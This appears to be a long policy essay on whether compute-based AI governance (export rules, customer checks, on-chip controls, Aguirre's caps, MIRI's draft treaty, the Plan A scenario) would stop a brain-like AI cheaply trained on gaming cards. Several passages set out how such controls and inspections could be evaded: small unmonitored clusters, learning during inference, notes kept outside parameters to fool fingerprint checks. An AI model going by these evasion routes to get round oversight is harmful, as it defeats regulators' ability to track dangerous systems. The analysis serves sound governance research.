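An export rule that counts only arithmetic speed can miss chips that are good at running AI. Nvidia's H20 is slow at arithmetic, but this matters much less when it runs a language model, because generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Counting bandwidth as well would close that gap, but it would do little about a brain-like AI in the low case, where one gaming card can read all of a copy's stored knowledge a hundred times per second. To stop such a copy, the limit would have to cover the better gaming cards. A buyer could also make up for slower chips by buying more, and an export rule doesn't affect people in the exporting country.

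Customer checks are meant to reveal who is buying or renting computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the US government introduced such rules in January 2026. Chipmakers must identify their customers as banks do, prove that those customers identify their own customers, and have an outside laboratory confirm how fast the chips are. The rules accompanied a decision to sell certain chips to China, so they may not apply to other sales. A congressional committee has recommended passing the Remote Access Security Act to stop Chinese firms from lawfully renting advanced computing power they couldn't buy.

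In the high case, these checks would work well. One copy would occupy 1,250 H100s, and a cloud company would know a customer of that size. In the low case, Byrnes thinks ten H100s rented for two weeks might be enough to train a human-level AI, and someone who rented them would look like any other small customer. The company would have the customer's real name and no reason to investigate further. Someone who used their own gaming cards would never deal with a cloud company.

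### Controls built into the chips

A chip could report where it is, count how much it computes or stop working unless it regularly received permission. The same committee wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. That would help against smuggling, but a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing.

The draft treaty described below cites an estimate that controls able to resist a government cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions would be possible within months. According to the draft, there was no known significant progress in the year after that estimate. It also estimates that, once developed, the controls could be added to existing chips in one to two years, provided governments already knew where the chips were.

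Nobody has that information for gaming cards. Manufacturers could put controls into new cards, but the old ones would keep working without them. A control would also have to detect a brain-like AI, which might not show the usual signs of training. For example, training a large language model involves heavy traffic between chips, but an AI that learned on one card would produce none.

### A cap on running speed

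In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting the computing power used both to train AI and to run it. His example caps training at 10^27 FLOP and inference at 10^20 FLOP/s. An AI that exceeded either cap would be illegal until governments agreed to raise it. A closely connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

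His method of counting is broader than the one in current laws. It includes every computation that could have affected an AI's output, so the total for a small model that learned from a large one would also include the computing used to train the large one. The inference rate is the computing added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. For an AI running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the hardware it runs on.

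The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, enough for 800,000 separately learning copies in the low case but only 80 in the high case. It's unclear when copies should count together. If copies exchange messages, each affects what the others produce, so Aguirre's definition seems to cover their combined computing power. If they work independently and are counted separately, each low-case copy uses a millionth of the cap, however many are running.

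The permission rule is stricter. A cluster just below its threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s could run almost 8,000 copies in the low case, 800 in the middle case and none in the high case. The rule would therefore prevent harms that need tens of thousands of copies in one place, but not those that need only twenty.

Besides limits on computing, Aguirre would require official approval before training any AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and a demonstration of safety before its use. A hobbyist who trained a human-level AI at home without approval would break that rule, but someone would have to find out before it could be enforced. Developers of such AI would normally have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless. However, Aguirre exempts those who stay below a computing threshold set at least ten times lower than the caps. An AI on a gaming card would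 easily fall below that threshold, so its developer would be exempt.

### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal with limits near the amount of computing power a small owner might have is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Either country could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body.

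The draft sets four main limits:

- **Chip clusters.** Owners must move any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Monitored training.** Training above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Banned training.** Nobody may train a new AI with more than 10^24 FLOP.
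- **Changes to older models.** People may keep using existing models, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

The cluster rule covers hardware that somebody could effectively repurpose for AI, so gaming cards should count. If each card runs at a tenth of an H100's speed, an owner could keep 160 of them without declaring them. The draft also forbids splitting a large cluster to get below the limit, or connecting small ones to do a job together.

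Suppose somebody secretly trains a brain-like AI on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring. At half their rated speed, the chips provide 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s in total. If the AI needs twenty years of experience (about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds) and running it takes 10^14 FLOP/s, training takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about three months on this cluster.

| Speed of one copy | Training total | Rule in the draft | Training time on 16 H100s | Copies afterwards |
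|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s (low case) | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval | 3 months | 80 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (middle case) | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval | 2.5 years | 8 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (high case) | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Banned | 250 years | 0 |

Training in the low and middle cases stays below the ban, by factors of about 16 and 1.6. Both cases exceed the threshold above which training needs approval, and inspectors would have to refuse approval because a newly discovered method would not be on the approved list. The owner would therefore be breaking the treaty, but on hardware that the treaty doesn't monitor. The cluster rule works very well in the high case, where a single copy would need about 80 times as many chips as the limit allows. Training in that case would also exceed the ban by a factor of 63.

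The three-month estimate may be too long. Scher and colleagues assume a trainer can use less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on an H100. That would shorten the low case to about six weeks. Byrnes's guess of ten H100s for two weeks comes to only 6 × 10^21 FLOP at half speed, which is below the threshold for approval. If he is right, someone could train a human-level AI without breaking any of the draft's limits on computing.

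Those limits don't restrict how many copies of a trained AI someone runs on a small cluster. Scher and colleagues explain that their framework focuses on preventing training, and that controlling inference would need more invasive measures. Governments would need those measures if someone had already trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe just by running.

### Why the limits are where they are

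MIRI would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably know that before the AI is trained. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much computing superintelligence needs, either. It compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. MIRI therefore chose to ban training above a threshold slightly below the compute used to train strong 2025 models such as DeepSeek-R1. Training a model up to that threshold would cost about a million dollars.

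They also expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and methods to improve in the meantime. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and say the recent trend looks faster. They call their choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough for superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty begins, and that 10^22 would not be enough even with methods discovered illegally afterwards. The cheap-training hypothesis directly challenges the second part of that gamble.

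The limit of 16 chips is a compromise between danger and practicality. An unmonitored cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold, even with the faster arithmetic, and few individuals own one. MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and MIRI concedes in its explanation of the thresholds that 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

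One reader of the draft treaty objected that its limit of 16 chips was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 chips around 2,000 years. Since those runs hadn't caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested allowing 64 chips, which would need about 50 years to match the leading models even with methods ten times more efficient. One of the treaty's authors replied that they disagreed mostly because they had different targets in mind. The treaty is meant to stop training at 10^24 FLOP, well below the leading models.

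The objection is reasonable if AI continues to need as much computing as it does today. In the low case, 64 chips would cut training to about three weeks and could then run 320 copies. Lowering the limit would help only gradually. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version of the text, notes that 16 chips is twice the number described as clearly safe in the accompanying book. In the low case, eight chips would take six months to train the AI and could then run 40 copies.

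The limit would also have to fall as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a task fell threefold a year, a task that took 16 chips would take one after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect consumer computers to eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

### Banning the research

MIRI's draft addresses this problem by restricting research as well as hardware. It covers research that would greatly reduce the computing needed for general AI, allow training outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. The coalition would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the research.

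This is the only part of the treaty that could stop a brain-like AI before anyone trained it. The commentary lists "brain-inspired AI" among the approaches the coalition might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect such alternatives to need far less computing than current methods, and say that the agreement "would not be robust to their success".

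To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in risky organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. A government could keep in touch with many of them. But a neuroscientist who had never worked on AI might be the one to discover a brain-like method, and the draft acknowledges that a small project on a different approach might need only a few people and common hardware.

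The coalition could also demand to inspect a suspicious site in a member country. The United States and China would both have to agree, each country could receive at most 20 such inspections a year, and the host would have 24 hours to open the site. An owner could stop some visible activity at a data centre in that time, but could hardly move all of its chips. In the low case, however, the owner could send the AI abroad in 13 minutes over a fast home connection. The inspection could still be useful, because inspectors might seize the hardware and learn who was involved.

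The treaty might delay the discovery, perhaps by years, because restrictions on research have worked for some military technologies and many scientists would obey the law. The treaty would be much less useful after the discovery, because a method that fits in a short paper is even easier to pass on than a trained AI. A government would also have to start the ban while brain-like AI still looked unlikely to succeed, which is when the ban would be hardest to justify.

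### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to research. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They slow the improvement of methods but keep building data centres, because chips are easier to guard than ideas.

Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that each government would eventually be able to stop the chips in the other's data centres. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes audited sites holding 98.5 percent of chips. The plan assumes that the inspection technology will take one or two years to develop, and that about ten years remain before computing that nobody can track becomes a serious threat.

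The plan allows for some cheating. It estimates that a well-run secret project in China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power when the deal begins. One branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide. With language models, this leaves the secret project far behind, but the same chips could run 4 million brain-like copies in the low case. One author puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the deal at around 20 percent, but that estimate is for the plan's own scenario, in which progress depends heavily on computing power.

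The plan would ban the release of new open-weight models but require companies to publish the research behind their models. Publication is meant to stop one company or country from gaining too much power, since any company with the same amount of computing could then build a comparable AI. It would also let outsiders judge whether a model was safe.

If training takes little computing power, that requirement becomes the plan's greatest weakness. The "same amount of computing" might then mean a few gaming cards, so publishing the method would give the AI to everyone who owned them. Keeping the trained parameters secret would delay an imitator only by some training time. Even perfect control of the remaining 98.5 percent of chips would make little difference to someone using gaming cards at home.

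A reader made a similar argument under the project's announcement, quoting Byrnes and calling for criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods and security clearances for researchers. One of the authors replied that the plan already tries to slow the improvement of methods, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks. The author was open to stricter limits if there was political support and a way to reduce the harm. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials shared a secret method for very efficient superintelligence, either government could secretly use it.

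Publishing openly would help outsiders notice a dangerous discovery, but possibly only once it was too late to withdraw it. Secrecy would delay imitators but make it harder to know whether a government or company was already running the AI. We think the case for delaying publication would be much stronger if researchers had good reason to expect a method that worked on gaming cards than it is for improvements that only help owners of large data centres.

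The plan's growing stock of chips creates another problem. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down, AI progress could be far faster than before, and anyone could immediately use the published methods that governments had banned. For a brain-like AI, a hundred times as many chips could run a hundred times as many copies, whatever each copy's size.

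Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting methods improve slowly. It admits that improved methods could leak to secret projects, and suggests favouring methods that work only with a lot of computing power. That would be a sensible precaution against cheap training, but a government can't control which methods people outside its programme discover.

### Whether models below 10^26 FLOP undermine Plan A

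In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which led to a short debate about Plan A. backslashN argued that Plan A could publish research safely only if the governments monitored every cluster large enough to use it. If leading models needed less computing than people had thought, small unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous, or might be already. Another participant concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

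Vladimir Nesov replied that the consequences depended on how much computing power the dangerous abilities needed. Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, not all, so he thought the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He guessed that a rival would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match the first version of Fable, and more to match its successor. He did lower some estimates. For example, he now thought Anthropic might have trained its Opus 4 models with half the hardware he had previously assumed. He expected the company's next large model to take around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

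Nesov's figures are guesses, but his reply is persuasive about small clusters, because 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need 400 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. His reply is less reassuring about secret government projects. A site with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that governments could usually detect, could perform that much computation in under eight months, and the 500,000 hidden H100s in Plan A's scenario could do it in five days. A secret project would still need the right data and methods, but Plan A would publish much of the research.

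MIRI's ban threshold is a hundred times lower than 10^26 FLOP, so staying below 10^26 FLOP doesn't by itself exempt Anthropic's models. Being below 10^26 FLOP also doesn't put today's AI close to the cheap-training hypothesis, because the low-case total of 6 × 10^22 FLOP is about 1,600 times smaller.

### When running is also learning

Under both plans, inspectors would check what monitored chips are doing. In MIRI's draft, they would first find out whether a site is running an existing AI or training a new one. Training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could install slow cables that allow only inference. They could also limit the chips' speed or memory bandwidth, or repeat some of the declared work to confirm that the owner described it correctly.

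These checks assume that running an AI leaves its parameters unchanged. A brain-like AI that learned continually would change them with every task. The draft's definition of a training run covers any process that improves an AI's parameters through learning, so such an AI would count as being in training whenever it worked.

Inspectors could try to count this training against the limits, but that could ban an AI after four years of safe office work and leave a dangerous copy legal for centuries. A low-case copy would pass the approval threshold after about three years of ordinary work and the ban threshold after more than 300. If 80 copies merged what they learned every night, and inspectors counted their computing together, the group would pass the approval threshold in two weeks and the ban threshold in four years.

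Slow connections between chips wouldn't help either. In the low case, each copy fits on one chip and can learn without a connection to any other. In the middle case, each copy needs only a few chips. Slow connections would make it harder to merge what the copies learn, but each copy could still become an expert on its own.

A better check would be to record a digital fingerprint of the parameters and confirm each day that it hadn't changed. This could work at a declared site if the owner agreed to run the AI without letting it learn. Learning is one of the AI's most valuable abilities, though, so owners would have a strong reason to cheat. The AI could also become better informed without changing the fingerprint, by keeping notes outside its parameters and using them later.

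Inspectors could repeat the work to confirm what the AI had computed, if the owner had saved its parameters at the start of the day and everything it received afterwards. But they would still have to judge whether what it had learned was dangerous. An AI that helped design vaccines might learn a great deal about viruses without doing anything forbidden. MIRI itself says that it is much harder to check whether an existing AI is doing dangerous work than whether someone is creating a new one.

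Safety tests would also go out of date if a model could gain new abilities in use. In a passage of Plan A quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning in 2031. Regulators had relied on studying each model before release, which would no longer be enough. After threats and bargaining between the American and Chinese presidents, both countries ban the technique.

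That would be the right kind of rule for data centres, but in the scenario, companies and non-profits worldwide learn of the result before the ban. According to the passage, continual learning would greatly help any secret project. If the method needed only a few chips, it would also help many other people.

Aguirre's method avoids the false distinction between computing used for training and for running by adding up all the computing behind an output. A regulator could adopt this method with much lower limits. The regulator would then know how much computing an AI had used in total, but would still need another way to find out what the AI had learned.

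The critic who quoted Plan A also worries that monitoring would harm privacy. The plan would give governments physical access to most AI work, including what people wrote to the AI, and would guarantee that only a small part of that work went unrecorded. Properly checking an AI that learns during use would require even closer access, because anything a customer told it might change what it could do.

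### How low a limit would have to be

The right cluster limit depends on how many copies are dangerous. The table shows how many H100-equivalents are needed to run a given number of copies, assuming that chips reach half their rated speed and that each copy learns separately. A limit has to be below that figure to prevent an owner from running that many copies at one unmonitored site.

| Number of copies to prevent | Low case | Middle case | High case |
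|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1,250 |
| 20 | 4 | 40 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 1.25 million |

MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would prevent a thousand copies from running at one site in every case. It would also prevent twenty in the middle case, while affecting few private citizens. In the low case, preventing twenty would take a limit below four H100-equivalents, or 40 gaming cards. That lower limit would require some film studios, research groups and internet cafés to register, but hardly any households.

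An owner could still break the rule by using several sites. Thirteen clusters of 16 chips could run 1,000 low-case copies, and the copies would need only ordinary internet connections to cooperate. Finding the clusters would depend on sales records, informants and luck. The mining bans suggest that many small sites would survive.

To prevent even one copy from running in the low case, the limit would have to be below 0.2 H100-equivalents, the capacity of two gaming cards. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so this limit would cover many gaming PCs. If the chips reached their full speed, one card could run a copy, and a government would have to control individual machines.

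Astral Codex Ten argues that chip regulation need not lead to mass surveillance. It compares Plan A's rules to those for prescription drugs such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections while most people notice little. The comparison is fair for data-centre chips, since a few large companies make and buy most of them. Plan A exempts today's laptops and phones because training one leading model would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the world's consumer devices, linked together. If the number of such devices seemed likely to double, governments could tax them or require manufacturers to redesign their chips.

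With a brain-like AI, that margin of safety would disappear, because one device would be enough to run it. Controls might then have to cover customers, as they do with drugs. A shop might have to record everyone who bought a powerful card, and owners might have to report a sale or a theft. Such a register would cost much less than a pandemic, and could help police who already had a suspect. But it would miss cards that people already owned, and wouldn't show how anyone used their cards.

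Finding out whether people were secretly running an AI on gaming cards at home would require inspecting homes or monitoring private computers with software. Suppose a country had registered 10 million gaming cards in separate homes, and 100 of them secretly ran an AI. Inspectors who chose homes at random would visit an average of 100,000 for each one they found. If electricity records narrowed the search to 1 percent of the homes without missing any of the 100, inspectors would still visit an average of 1,000 for each one they found, and nearly all of the people they visited would be using their cards for games.
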